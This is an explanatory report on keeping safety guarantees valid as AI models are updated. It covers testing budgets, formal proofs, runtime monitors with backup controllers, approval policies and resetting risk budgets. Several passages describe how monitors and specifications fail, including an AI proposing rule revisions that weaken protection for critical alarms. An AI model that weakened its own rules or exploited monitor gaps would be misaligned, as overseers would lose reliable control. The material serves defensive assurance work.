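Suppose the operator in the running example plans ten versions of a million steps each and gives half the 1% budget to false certificates and half to operation. Divided equally, this allows each certificate a 0.05% chance of being false and each version a 0.05% risk in service. The second figure means a failure rate of at most half in a billion. By the failure-free testing rule, the number of steps that each version has to pass without a failure is

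ln(1/0.0005) / 0.0000000005 ≈ 15.2 billion

This is about 15,000 times as many steps as the version will take in its 100 days of service. At 10,000 steps a day, the test would last more than 4,000 years.

A good version would probably not pass either. To have a 90% chance of completing 15.2 billion steps without a failure, it would need a true failure rate of about seven in a trillion, some 70 times lower than the limit. A test that tolerates a few failures would pass more good versions, but it would have to be even longer.

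More frequent updates require more testing. If the operator updated the system every day, it would go through 1,000 versions of 10,000 steps each. The failure-rate limit would stay the same, but each version would need 24.4 billion tests, or about 2.4 million for every step it runs in service.

The methods described above help only a little. If false certificates get a tenth of the budget instead of half, the requirement falls to about 10.2 billion steps. Passing on unused error probability after each approval, as Dejavu does, would cut the tenth version's test from 15.2 billion to 10.6 billion. People need to judge only the steps on which two versions disagree, but if that is 1% of steps, they still have to judge 152 million, and the operator has to run all 15.2 billion to find them.

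The operator can save even more tests by no longer certifying that each version's failure rate is below the limit. The two-budget bound counts every false certificate as a catastrophe, although a version just above the limit is hardly more dangerous than one just below it. The operator can instead bound the chance that a version passes m tests and then fails within its n steps of service. For a failure rate p, this chance is at most np(1 − p)^m, which never exceeds n/(em) for any p, by the same reasoning as Bishop's bound for a hidden software fault. Keeping the total for ten versions within 1% then takes about 368 million failure-free tests per version. This is about 40 times fewer than before, but still 368 times the version's service life, or a century of real use. Every rejected candidate also needs a share of the budget, so the required number of tests rises if some versions fail theirs.

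*Black-box testing*, which judges a system only by its behaviour, can therefore support this budget only if the operator can run hundreds of millions of realistic steps for every update and recognise the failure whenever it occurs. Simulation might supply enough steps, but the tests cannot show that the simulation is realistic enough.

Testing becomes much more practical if most of the confidence in each version comes from other evidence. Suppose the operator has good grounds for 99% confidence that each new version meets the limit of half in a billion. The tests then only have to address the remaining 1% of doubt, and about 7.4 million failure-free steps per version would keep all ten versions within the 1% budget. An operator could run that many steps in simulation for every update, but the 99% confidence would have to come from something other than these tests, such as a safeguard that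 limits what the system can do regardless of which model it uses.

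## Guarantees that stay valid when the model is replaced

A safeguard outside the model could provide a guarantee that stays valid when the model is replaced, because the operator can leave the safeguard unchanged. An update voids a guarantee only if it changes something the guarantee depends on. An operator who knows what each guarantee depends on can therefore avoid establishing them all again after every update.

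### The parts of a certificate

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), keeps the parts of a formal certificate separate. For a payment agent, for example, the world model describes what happens after the agent acts, including that the bank holds every transfer for an hour and will cancel it on request. The specification states that no money may reach an account outside an approved list. The system is the agent, with its weights and the software around them. The proof shows that this system meets the specification in this world model, at least with a stated probability.

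The proof comes in a form that a small, formally verified program can check, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. The guarantee still holds if that AI is replaced, but it may not hold if the AI that the proof is about is replaced.

| Change | World model | Specification | System | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Still applies | Still applies | Different | Needs redoing |
| New tool | Lacks the tool's effects | May omit the tool's harms | Different | Needs redoing |
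| New environment | May be wrong | Still applies | Same | Correct, but about the wrong world |
| Revised specification | Still applies if it covers the new terms | Different | Same | Holds only if the new specification is no stricter |

A wrong world model is the hardest problem to notice, because the proof still passes every check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes perception software that omits a pedestrian from its description of a scene. The planning software's conclusions may all follow correctly from that description and still be wrong about the road.

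A research agenda for machines such as self-driving cars and drones proposes giving each component a contract that lists what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. If an updated component still meets its contract, engineers may need to recheck only that component. But an update that changes how components describe the world to each other can invalidate several claims at once.

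### Reusing parts of an old proof

Researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed to redo a proof. Most of this work concerns small networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero. To prove that no input in some region leads to a forbidden output, a verifier calculates bounds on the value of each neuron. If the bounds are too loose to prove this, the verifier picks a neuron and treats its two cases separately. Repeating this produces a tree of cases, and the proof is complete when the bounds rule out a forbidden output in every leaf. In the worst case, the number of leaves doubles with each neuron.

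*Incremental verification* reuses this tree for a network with the same architecture and similar weights, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains. The verifier can start from the old leaves instead of the root. It still has to recalculate the bounds in each leaf, but it doesn't have to search for a useful way to split the cases. The old leaves cover every possibility whatever the weights are, so starting there cannot make the new proof wrong. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) does the same for a series of slightly different questions about a single network.

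Two papers from 2026 also keep the network fixed and change only the question put to the verifier. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) records combinations of cases that the verifier has already ruled out and reuses them for later questions, which made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. Reusing them is sound only if the new question adds no inputs and no forbidden outputs. The old results therefore do not carry over when an operator discovers a new harm and needs to forbid more outputs, or when the weights change.

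*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, August 2026), the newest work, examines when reusing proofs helps. The proofs are stored as *templates*. A template is a range of values for the neurons in one layer, for which the verifier has already proved that the remaining layers give the right answer. If a new question leads only to values within that range, the verifier can stop there. A template therefore stays valid after retraining if the layers after it are unchanged. Otherwise, the verifier has to prove it again.

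The experiments used image classifiers with 1,400 to 8,448 neurons. The property to prove was that changing any three pixels would not change the answer. In one set of tests, an existing way of using templates made verification 1.01 to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and 1% to 14% slower on others. A template has to be broad to cover many questions, but broad ranges lead to loose bounds, which can make the proof fail. The paper's method, which skips templates when a trial run suggests they won't help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing one.

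The speedup is limited because the verifier still has to process the layers before the template. If all L layers take equally long and the template comes after layer k, verification can become at most L/k times as fast. For a template after the second of seven layers, the limit is 3.5 times.

*Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) compares methods for guaranteeing updates. One of them, *differential verification*, bounds how far the new network's outputs can differ from the old network's. If the proof for the old network left a margin larger than this bound, its conclusion also holds for the new network.

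None of this helps much with a large language model, because nobody has a complete proof of its behaviour to reuse. Zheng and colleagues consider full verification of general-purpose models far from technically feasible, and point out that correct behaviour is hard even to specify for many open-ended tasks. They recommend concentrating proofs on the parts of the system around the model.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

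Zheng and colleagues build on the *Simplex architecture*, in which a capable but unproven controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks its actions. If the monitor cannot establish that a proposed action is safe, the system blocks the action or switches to a simpler backup controller that engineers have proved safe. The backup might make a car brake or a drone hover.

A state is recoverable if the backup would keep the system within its specification from then on. Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor allows an action only if every state that could follow, according to the world model, is also recoverable. The system is then still in a recoverable state after the first step, and by the same reasoning after every later step. This proof does not depend on any property of the model that proposes the actions, so the operator can replace the weights without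 redoing it.

Monitoring is also easier than verifying the whole network. Dalrymple notes that proving every possible case in advance may take exponential computation, whereas a runtime check only has to handle the current case. For the payment agent, the monitor could compare each transfer with the approved list while the bank holds it. If the recipient is not on the list, the backup cancels all held transfers and passes later payments to a clerk.

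If there is a 0.3% chance that such a monitor has a design flaw, the possible flaw adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the lifetime risk, however many times the operator replaces the model. If the operator instead tests each version separately, every update adds a new chance of a false certificate.

This advantage depends on the monitor working whatever the model proposes. If the monitor is an AI model that, like the clerk who checks drafts, misses a fixed share of what it should catch, a new agent that proposes a hundred times as many dangerous payments makes the failure rate a hundred times as high. The new agent's errors may also be harder for the monitor to recognise.

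Settings chosen by testing can also make the guarantee depend on the model, because thresholds that suited the old model may be wrong for its replacement. Zheng and colleagues expect engineers to test where a system starts to fail and use the results to set some thresholds, such as how much uncertainty the monitor tolerates. They stress that such thresholds are not formal guarantees.

The backup also has to be safe in whatever state the model leaves the system. Cancelling a payment is usually harmless, but an agent that stops halfway through reconfiguring a power grid may leave it in a dangerous state. Even with a sound monitor and backup, a bad model makes the system less useful, since a new agent that triggers the backup every day leaves the clerk to make the payments.

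### Certifying every allowed path

Sun and colleagues, whose continual validation tests each new version of an AI analyst, also describe a test that does not depend on the language model. It requires that the agent follow only a fixed set of analysis paths and that fixed code turn the data into a decision on each path. The validator then tests the *any-path rule*, which returns yes whenever at least one allowed path would. The agent can wrongly return yes only if some path does, so its rate of wrong yes decisions cannot exceed the rule's. The operator can change the language model, the prompts or the provider without new simulations, as long as the allowed paths stay the same.

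One of their examples uses two tests of whether two drugs are equivalent, each with an error rate near 5%. An agent that tries the second test whenever the first fails to show equivalence has an error rate of 5.87%. This is also the any-path rate, so no language model choosing between these two tests can have a higher error rate.

Different models can take quite different paths with the same data and options, so a test of one model's choices is weak evidence about another's. The any-path rule also protects the operator if a provider changes a hosted model without notice. An operator who instead validated a complete version has to keep using a fixed snapshot of the model.

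The same reasoning works for a risk budget. If an agent has five allowed paths, each with a failure rate of at most 0.1 in a billion, its overall failure rate is at most 0.5 in a billion.

The bound is useful only if fixed code makes every choice that could cause the failure. Suppose the payment agent can choose any of 200 approved suppliers. For every invoice, some allowed path pays the wrong supplier, so the any-path rate of wrong payments is 100%. The designer could instead have code read the supplier from the purchase order and let the model decide only whether to pay now or refer the invoice to the clerk.

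### A new tool, an omitted harm and an outdated world model

Suppose the operator gives the payment agent a company card. Card payments go through immediately, without reaching the monitor that checks bank transfers. The proof about transfers is still correct, but money can now reach an account outside the approved list. The allowed-paths guarantee lapses because nobody has tested the path the card adds, and an old proof about the model has no card-payment cases for a verifier to reuse. A safer design refuses every tool call that is not on a list of certified paths, so the agent cannot use the card until someone has certified its use.

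An omission in the specification is harder to guard against. Suppose the agent pays an approved supplier ten times for the same invoice. The specification forbids only payments to accounts that are not on the approved list, so the monitor allows all ten. Reused proofs and path tests would also miss the problem if they rely on the same specification. The omission may have mattered little while the old model rarely made duplicate payments. If the new model makes them more often, the guarantee still holds even though the harm has increased.

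Now suppose the bank introduces instant transfers. The monitor still detects a transfer to an account outside the list, but the backup can no longer cancel it. The allowed-paths guarantee has a similar weakness, because it covers only the scenarios the validator simulates. Dalrymple's plan therefore includes monitoring whether incoming data fit the world model, especially the assumptions the proof uses. Here the operator could check that transfers can still be cancelled by sending and cancelling a small one every day. The agent would then run on the false assumption for a day at most.

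### Revising the specification

An operator who discovers an omission in the specification has to revise it, and may want an AI system to propose the revision. But an AI that can freely rewrite its own rules may eliminate violations by weakening the rules. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, September 2026) sets out conditions for accepting revisions that an AI proposes.

These rules require a response to an event within a set time, with at least a set probability. For example, a rule may require hospital staff to respond to alarms about low blood oxygen. The designer fixes a protected core: the critical alarms that the rule must always cover and the response it must always require. The designer also limits the permitted deadlines and probabilities. Software rejects any proposal that changes the core or falls outside these limits.

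A proposal can meet these conditions and still be dangerous. If 5% of alarms are critical, staff who ignore all of them but respond to every other alarm still have an overall response rate of 95%. Lanotte therefore collects new outcomes after selecting a proposal, and accepts it only if lower confidence bounds on both the overall rate and the rate for critical events meet their thresholds. Successive revisions share a lifetime error budget.

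In simulations where every response to a critical event failed, a check of the overall rate alone accepted the proposal in all 200 runs when 1%, 3% or 5% of events were critical. No proposal passed when the check also covered the rate for critical events. The AI that made the proposals was not trying to cheat, since it ranked them by overall success and was never given the rate for critical events.

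Lanotte also simulated a hospital ward, where the AI proposed extending the deadline from three time units to eight. Under the new deadline, staff responded in time to 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of critical ones. The overall check accepted the change after 3,321 alarms, while the combined check never did. Each alarm keeps the deadline that applied when it was raised, so a later revision cannot turn a missed response into a success.

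Protecting a rare group requires a lot of data. In Lanotte's example, certifying a 90% response rate takes 928 critical alarms, even with no failures. If one alarm in a hundred is critical, that takes about 92,800 alarms in total. For a limit of one failure in a billion, the same bound would require more than a billion billion outcomes. A sharper bound could reduce this to billions.

The guarantee covers the outcomes collected before the revision takes effect, and extending it to later events requires assuming that conditions stay the same. The method also relies on the designer to identify the critical events. Once the operator accepts a stricter specification, someone still has to prove that the agent meets it.

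### ARIA's programme and its change of course

Dalrymple's plan aimed to make such proofs practical for AI systems that control power grids, supply chains and other complex operations. It centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that would help human experts build a world model and then ensure that an autonomous AI acted only within agreed specifications. The plan included version control for world models, specifications and proofs, so that people could make and track small changes as programmers do with code.

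Each safety guarantee would cover a finite period, so the risks allowed by successive guarantees would add up, as they do with time-limited approvals. A backup policy would take over whenever the main policy failed verification.

In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which gives two reasons for changing this plan. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Countries had also become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

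ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page puts the programme's total budget at £59 million. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, which combine software with physical processes, and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA says the pace of progress disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

The revised thesis keeps much of the original technical design, including runtime monitoring, version control, and joint certificates for systems made up of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. It also calls for incremental checking, so that adding a fact does not require rechecking the whole database. As a precedent for the thesis's work on cybersecurity, Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned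 helicopter.

Verified software partly avoids the problem of replaced models. A proof about a program holds regardless of which AI wrote the program, so a developer can switch models without losing the proof. Such a proof does not cover the decisions an agent makes once deployed, unless verified software limits what those decisions can do.

Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Anyone who relies on a proof also needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in use, so an operator who updates often has to record which versions of the software, world model and specification each proof covers.

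## Resetting the comparison version and the risk budget

An operator who keeps records of every version can compare a new version with any earlier one, and the choice affects how far the system can decline over many updates. After an update, the operator may want to reset the comparison by judging the next version against the updated one. They may also want to reset the risk budget by granting the system a new 1%. Either reset can look harmless each time and still let the total risk keep growing.

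### How small losses add up

Suppose the operator in the running example plans ten versions of a million steps each. The first fails once in a billion steps, and the operator approves each new version if its failure rate is at most 10% above the previous version's. If every version uses the full tolerance, the tenth has a failure rate of about 2.4 in a billion, and the lifetime risk is about 1.6% rather than 1%. If the operator instead compares every version with the first, no version can exceed 1.1 in a billion, and the lifetime risk is at most about 1.1%.

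Statisticians call such a decline *bio-creep*, a term borrowed from drug trials that aim to show only that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares a new drug with the most recently approved one, successive drugs can get gradually worse without any trial showing a large loss.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined this risk for medical software that its makers keep updating. They simulated software that makes a yes-or-no diagnosis and judged it by its *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. They called an update acceptable relative to an earlier version if it was better on at least one measure and at most five percentage points worse on the other. Their policies differed mainly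 in whether an update was compared with only the latest approved version, only the first one, or every version approved so far.

In one simulation, the manufacturer's proposals slowly got worse. Each was 2.5 points worse than the one before on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Every proposal was acceptable by that comparison, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. A manufacturer might propose such updates in good faith, for example to make the software cheaper or to use fewer inputs.

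In another simulation, the proposals improved for the first fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in service at the end of each simulation, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity was nearly the same.

| Policy | Proposals slowly decline | Proposals improve and decline in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
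| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When the proposed updates slowly got worse, the policy that compared each update with the latest version let through about nine on average. Both measures fell by about seven points, more than the margin allowed in any single comparison. The policies that compared updates with the first version or with all approved versions let through only about one each.

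Comparing with the first version failed when the proposals alternately improved and declined. The first version was poor, so even the declining proposals usually beat it. The policy therefore approved about 42 updates, many of which replaced a better version with a worse one. Comparing with all approved versions worked in both simulations. If every test result is correct, that policy never lets a measure fall more than five points below the best approved version.

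This protection slows down good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was four points better on both measures than the version in service, sensitivity over 20 rounds averaged 75.3% when the policy compared proposals against all versions, 77.1% when it compared them against the latest version, and 79.0% when it approved everything. All three policies ended at about 80%, so the lower averages reflect delay in reaching that level.

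Comparing an update with many earlier versions requires more tests, but the policy does not have to divide its allowance for errors among them. It runs the comparisons in order, from the oldest approved version to the latest, and stops as soon as the update fails one. An unacceptable update can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail. The chance of this is at most the error probability of a single test, however many earlier versions there are.

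These policies need measures that the operator can estimate. A margin of five percentage points is 50 million times the failure rate allowed in the running example. An operator could use such a policy to keep near misses from becoming more common, for instance by comparing how often each version of the payment agent drafts a payment to the wrong recipient. The operator would still need a separate reason to believe that a near miss is no more likely than before to lead to a failure.

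### Earning back the allowance for errors

The policy that compares each proposal with all approved versions can still make mistakes, so Feng and colleagues limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a rolling window of 15 rounds. Each proposal uses part of this allowance when its tests begin, and that part becomes available again when the tests drop out of the window. If the manufacturer makes one proposal per round and every proposal gets an equal share, each share is an error probability of slightly more than 1%.

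A rolling window is a kind of reset. It limits the mistakes in any one window, but over 150 rounds it permits about two bad approvals. An endless window would limit bad approvals over the system's whole life, but the policy would use up its risk budget without regaining any of it. The tests would become so strict that they would reject almost everything, including real improvements. Statisticians call this *alpha-death*, after the Greek letter they use for the error probability.

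The shrinking error shares used to certify a long series of updates cause less trouble if the developer can run more tests. In this simulated approval process, however, each proposal has a deadline, usually five rounds, and the manufacturer cannot make patients arrive faster. It may not collect enough evidence in time for a small improvement to pass a very strict test.

Another option is to restore the allowance as a reward for a proven improvement. Feng and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration in effect does this already, because each clinical trial starts with a new error allowance. In their version, an update earns a reward only if it proves better than the previous *benchmark* on at least one measure and no worse on any, and it then becomes the new benchmark. Approval alone doesn't earn a reward, because a developer could then alternate between two versions that are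 each acceptable relative to the other and collect a new allowance every time.

Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing good updates. They suggest that experts could carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between. New evidence from the review, rather than the mere passage of time, would then justify restoring the error allowance.

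### When the population changes

These policies also assume that the patients stay broadly the same. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when the ranking of versions keeps changing, so that an update looks better in some months and worse in others. The policy that compares each update with all approved versions then approved updates that looked good only at the time. Sensitivity and specificity ended at about 63%, compared with 77% for a system that never changed.

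Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a method for changing populations. It runs several approval strategies side by side, ranging from approving every update to using none of them. After each round, the method adjusts the strategies' weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−λ × loss)

The loss measures a strategy's errors on recent cases with known answers, and λ controls how quickly the weights respond. The software then uses a weighted mix of the strategies' recommendations. It can also *abstain* from making a prediction, for example by leaving the case to a doctor, and abstaining counts as a fixed loss.

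Feng proved that this method can keep the expected average loss within the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin, even if the developer proposes bad updates. The proof assumes that the population changes by no more than a known amount within a set number of rounds. In simulations, the method abstained more when population changes kept making newly approved versions worse, and it approved updates quickly when the data were stable.

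A limit on the average expected loss could in principle serve as a lifetime budget. If the expected failure rate averages one in a billion over 10 million steps, the lifetime risk is at most 1%. But the method learns from observed losses, and an operator whose system has never had a serious failure has none. A newly published attack could also change the failure rate by far more in one round than the proof allows.

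Refusing all updates can also let a model get worse when the population changes. In ten years of intensive-care records, the loss of a model that predicted hospital deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10 when nobody updated it. Approving every quarterly update kept the average loss at 0.075, and Feng's method kept it at about 0.08.

Feng also tested models that predicted the star rating of a Yelp review from its text. The average error of a model trained on reviews from January 2008 rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over about ten years. By the end, a new version with an error of 1.1 stars would have beaten the original, although it was much less accurate than the original was in 2008. An operator who compares new versions with an old one therefore also needs a limit that does not loosen as the old version gets worse.

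### The argument for a new budget

Suppose the system in the running example has completed its 10 million steps without a failure and used its whole risk budget, and the operator wants to run it for another 10 million. The operator might argue that the risk already taken can't be undone, and that the system survived it. On this argument, it should be reasonable to accept another 1% risk, because 1,000 days of service justified the first 1% and the next 1,000 days are worth just as much.

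Part of this argument is right. Someone deciding today whether to continue should compare future risk with future benefit, and the risk of steps that have already passed safely is neither. But the original budget covered the whole deployment, and nothing in the argument prevents the operator from using it again after another 1,000 days. If the operator receives k grants of 1%, the lifetime risk can reach

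1 − 0.99^k

This is 9.6% after ten grants and passes 50% after 69.

The operator could make the same argument after a single day without a failure, because that day's risk cannot be undone either. If the operator set a new 1% budget every day and the system took 10,000 steps a day, the allowed failure rate would be one in a million per step, a thousand times what the original budget allowed. Over 1,000 days, the system would almost certainly fail.

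### How much of the budget survival returns

A clean record does entitle the operator to a small refund. Let B be the lifetime budget and r the risk that the completed steps carried. The system had a probability of 1 − r of surviving those steps. To keep the risk over its whole life within B, the risk over the remaining steps, given that it has survived so far, can be at most

(B − r) / (1 − r)

The operator who replaced the model after 4 million steps had planned a 0.4% risk for those steps. The remaining allowance is 0.006/0.996, or 0.6024%. Completing the steps without a failure therefore raises the allowance from 0.6% by only 0.0024 percentage points, far less than the 0.4 points the operator might hope to reclaim. An operator who always reclaimed the full 0.4 points would accept a lifetime risk of about 1.4%.

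Survival is also weak evidence that the system was as safe as planned. Even a system with ten times the planned failure rate would probably complete 10 million steps without a failure, so doing so raises the odds of the planned rate over the higher one by only about 9%.

Counting near misses can let the operator restore more of the risk budget. The payment agent's operator planned for 40 drafts with the wrong recipient in 4 million steps. If only ten occur, and the clerk still misses only one such draft in 10,000, the operator can count 0.1% against the budget instead of 0.4%. The operator has to choose this accounting method at the start. An operator who chose afterward would always pick the lower of the planned and counted risks, and the lifetime risk could exceed the budget.

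The Dejavu method for testing updated controllers can reuse its error allowance after a correct approval because that test could not have produced a false certificate. A step that passes safely still had a chance of causing a failure, so the operator cannot return its risk to the budget in the same way.

### Delayed harm and new stakes

The operator may also be wrong that the system has survived. An agent may have installed software with a flaw that an attacker will not exploit until next year, or made a disastrous payment that nobody will notice before the next audit. If failures can take up to 90 days to come to light, on day 1,000 the operator does not yet know whether the last 900,000 steps were safe. At the planned failure rate, those steps carry a 0.09% risk, which any new risk budget should include. A short waiting period before the reset cannot rule out harms that take years to appear.

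Even if the first 1% risk was reasonable, the second may not be. The original judgement depended on how much harm a failure would do, who would suffer it and what else could do the same work. By day 1,000, the agent may have moved from a small trial to a whole bank, it may handle larger payments, and a competitor may offer a safer agent.

The argument also looks weaker to a regulator responsible for many systems. Suppose 100 operators each receive a 1% budget, and each gets another whenever its system survives, up to a total of ten per operator. We would expect about ten of the systems to fail. Every remaining operator can truthfully say that its own system has survived, but the survivors' records leave out the systems that failed.

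### New names for the same system

If every new system receives its own budget, a developer has a reason to call each update a new system. The developer could also split one agent's work among ten products and claim ten budgets at once.

Feng and colleagues cite cases in which manufacturers changed medical products to extend a patent, keep prices high or make it harder for competitors to compare their own products. To prevent similar tactics with AI systems, a regulator could set a single risk budget for an activity, such as sending a bank's payments, and count the risk from every system that carries out that activity against it.

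### Accepting a risk per year

A defender of resets can reply that society often limits risk per unit of time without setting a total. Aviation regulators use failure rates per flight hour, and nuclear regulators use frequencies per reactor-year. People expect to need flights and electricity indefinitely, and each year of risk brings another year of benefit. A fixed lifetime total would eventually force people to stop flying and shut down reactors, unless failure rates kept falling fast enough.

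This position is reasonable, but the promise is different. The table shows the highest lifetime risk in the running example, depending on which unit the 1% applies to.

| The 1% limit applies to | Highest risk over 1,000 days |
|---|---|
| The whole deployment | 1% |
| Each year | 2.7% |
| Each of ten versions | 9.6% |
| Each version, with weekly updates | 76% |
| Each day | more than 99.99% |

If a system stays within a lifetime limit, it will probably never cause the specified failure. A yearly limit caps the risk in each year, but at 1% a year a failure becomes more likely than not within 69 years. To provide the original protection over 1,000 days, an operator would have to set the yearly limit at about 0.37%. A limit per version gives very little assurance, because the developer decides how many versions there will be.

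A yearly limit makes the most sense if the people at risk also benefit each year, can withdraw their consent, and could recover from a failure. It is harder to defend for a disaster that would permanently harm people who never had a say. Each year's decision-makers might accept a small risk that looks reasonable on its own, but over a century these risks could add up to a total that nobody would have accepted at the start.

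One way to check a plan for repeated resets is to calculate the total risk of the whole series in advance. Ten periods of 1,000 days, each with a risk of up to 1%, last about 27 years and have a total risk of up to 9.6%. Someone who would accept 1% for each period but refuse 9.6% for 27 years needs to explain the difference. A good explanation would be that each renewal depends on new evidence, so the operator will probably stop early if the system turns out to be dangerous. That reduces the total risk only if the evidence can reveal the danger before a failure occurs.

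### Apple's daily privacy budget

Apple adopted a renewable budget for *differential privacy*, a technique that adds random noise to data before they leave a user's device. This lets Apple learn about its users as a group while learning little about any one of them. The *privacy loss* measures how much an item may reveal. With a loss of 1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e (about 2.7), and a loss of 2 raises that limit to e² (about 7.4). Losses from successive items add up, much like the risks of successive steps.

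In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) analysed Apple's code to find out how it managed this budget. Each item sent to Apple had a privacy loss of 1 or 2, which was in line with the research literature. But the settings allowed a total loss of up to 16 a day across the first four kinds of data Apple had announced, which included emojis and newly typed words. That corresponds to a factor of nearly 9 million, so the mathematical guarantee was very weak even for a single day. One of the four kinds was not yet active on Macs, which lowered the maximum there to 6 a day.

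The software added a new allowance every day, carried over any that the user had not used, and set no lifetime limit, so at 16 a day the permitted loss after 100 days was 1,600. Carrying over the balance also allowed bursts. Someone who typed no emojis for 20 days and then typed two in each of ten languages could have all 20 sent within two days.

Apple could also increase the total by adding new categories of data, each with its own allowance. Tang and colleagues found that a test version of the next iPhone software raised the permitted daily loss by at least 29. Apple had raised the allowance for emojis and added a category for data about websites visited in Safari. A user who had agreed to the collection would not have known that the limit had changed.

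According to Tang and colleagues, Apple's only public comment on this budget was that it restricted submissions in a given period, attached no identifiers and periodically deleted the data from its servers. These measures may make it harder to combine what one person sends on different days, so the real loss may be smaller than the sum of the daily losses. Tang and colleagues thought this was worth studying, but they still wanted Apple to publish its settings, let users adjust them, and set meaningful limits for both a day and the lifetime of a device.

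Renewing a privacy budget is harder to justify than renewing a failure-risk budget, unless the company can no longer link its old data with the new. Data collected last year can still reveal information when the company combines it with this year's data, whereas a step that has truly passed without harm adds no further risk. The closest parallel for an AI agent is delayed harm, such as a hidden flaw that it left in a server.

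### How nuclear regulators limit changes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines a limit on each change to a plant with a limit on the plant's total risk. Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), explains how the NRC assesses proposed changes to a plant's licensing basis. The NRC first issued the guide in 1998, and the 2018 revision was still the latest on its *Power Reactors (Division 1)* list in February 2026.

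The main measure is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the core. The guide sorts changes by how much they would increase it:

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | The NRC considers the change, usually without requiring a calculation of the total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers the change only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
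| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC does not normally consider the change |

All these limits are ten times lower for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before protective measures take effect. The NRC treats the limits as indicative and also requires adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

Suppose a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000. Fifty changes that each add one in a million would double it to one in 10,000. A regulator who looked only at the latest change might never object, because each one is small. Under the guide, plant owners should therefore track the cumulative effect of their changes and report any that their current risk model does not include. If there are signs that the total is well above one in 10,000, they should look for ways to reduce it.

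The comparison version in this system changes because plant owners update the risk model to match the current plant, then measure the next change against the updated model. The total limit stays fixed, so repeated small increases in risk eventually reach it. An AI operator could do the same by comparing each new version with its predecessor while keeping a fixed limit on the failure rate.

The guide also restricts how owners may combine changes. A package can include both increases and reductions in risk, but an owner should not trade an increase from a likely event, such as a broken steam generator tube, for a reduction from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. An AI developer might similarly want to offset more frequent payment errors with a lower estimated risk from a rare attack. The estimate for the rare attack would probably be much less reliable, so the developer could be accepting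 a real increase in risk in return for a reduction that exists only in the estimate.

A proposed rule would set numerical limits on the changes that plant owners may make without a licence amendment. The NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025) describes the process for making such changes. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a July letter to the NRC's chairman, each change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to the yearly core damage frequency, and the cumulative frequency would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. The plant in the example could then make about 100 changes of the maximum size, instead of 50, before reaching the cumulative limit.

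Such a rule depends heavily on the risk model. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards points out that the rule raises questions about the model's quality and uncertainty, and about updates that depart from the approved baseline. If a revised model gives a lower risk estimate, the owner gains room for further changes even though the plant is no safer. This is fair if the old estimate was wrong, but it also gives the owner a way to reset the risk budget by changing the calculation.

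Neither nuclear limit caps the risk over a plant's lifetime. If a reactor's annual chance of core damage stayed at one in 10,000, its chance over 40 years would be about 0.4%. Across 100 such reactors, the chance of at least one core damage accident would be about 33%. A lifetime budget for a widely used AI system has to cover all copies, so the NRC's accounting method would need an additional limit on total exposure.

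### When a reset is defensible

An operator can reasonably make the newest version the standard of comparison if a fixed limit on the failure rate still applies. Without such a limit, the new standard should at least have proved better than the old one on new data, as Feng and colleagues require for a benchmark. Occasionally comparing the newest version directly with the first can also reveal a slow decline.

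A new risk budget is much harder to justify because it increases the lifetime budget. If the system in the running example receives another 1% for a second 1,000 days, the risk over all 2,000 days can reach 1.99%. The operator should therefore tell the people who bear the risk that they are being asked to accept nearly 2% in total. An operator who expects to request two renewals should state a total of about 3% at the start.

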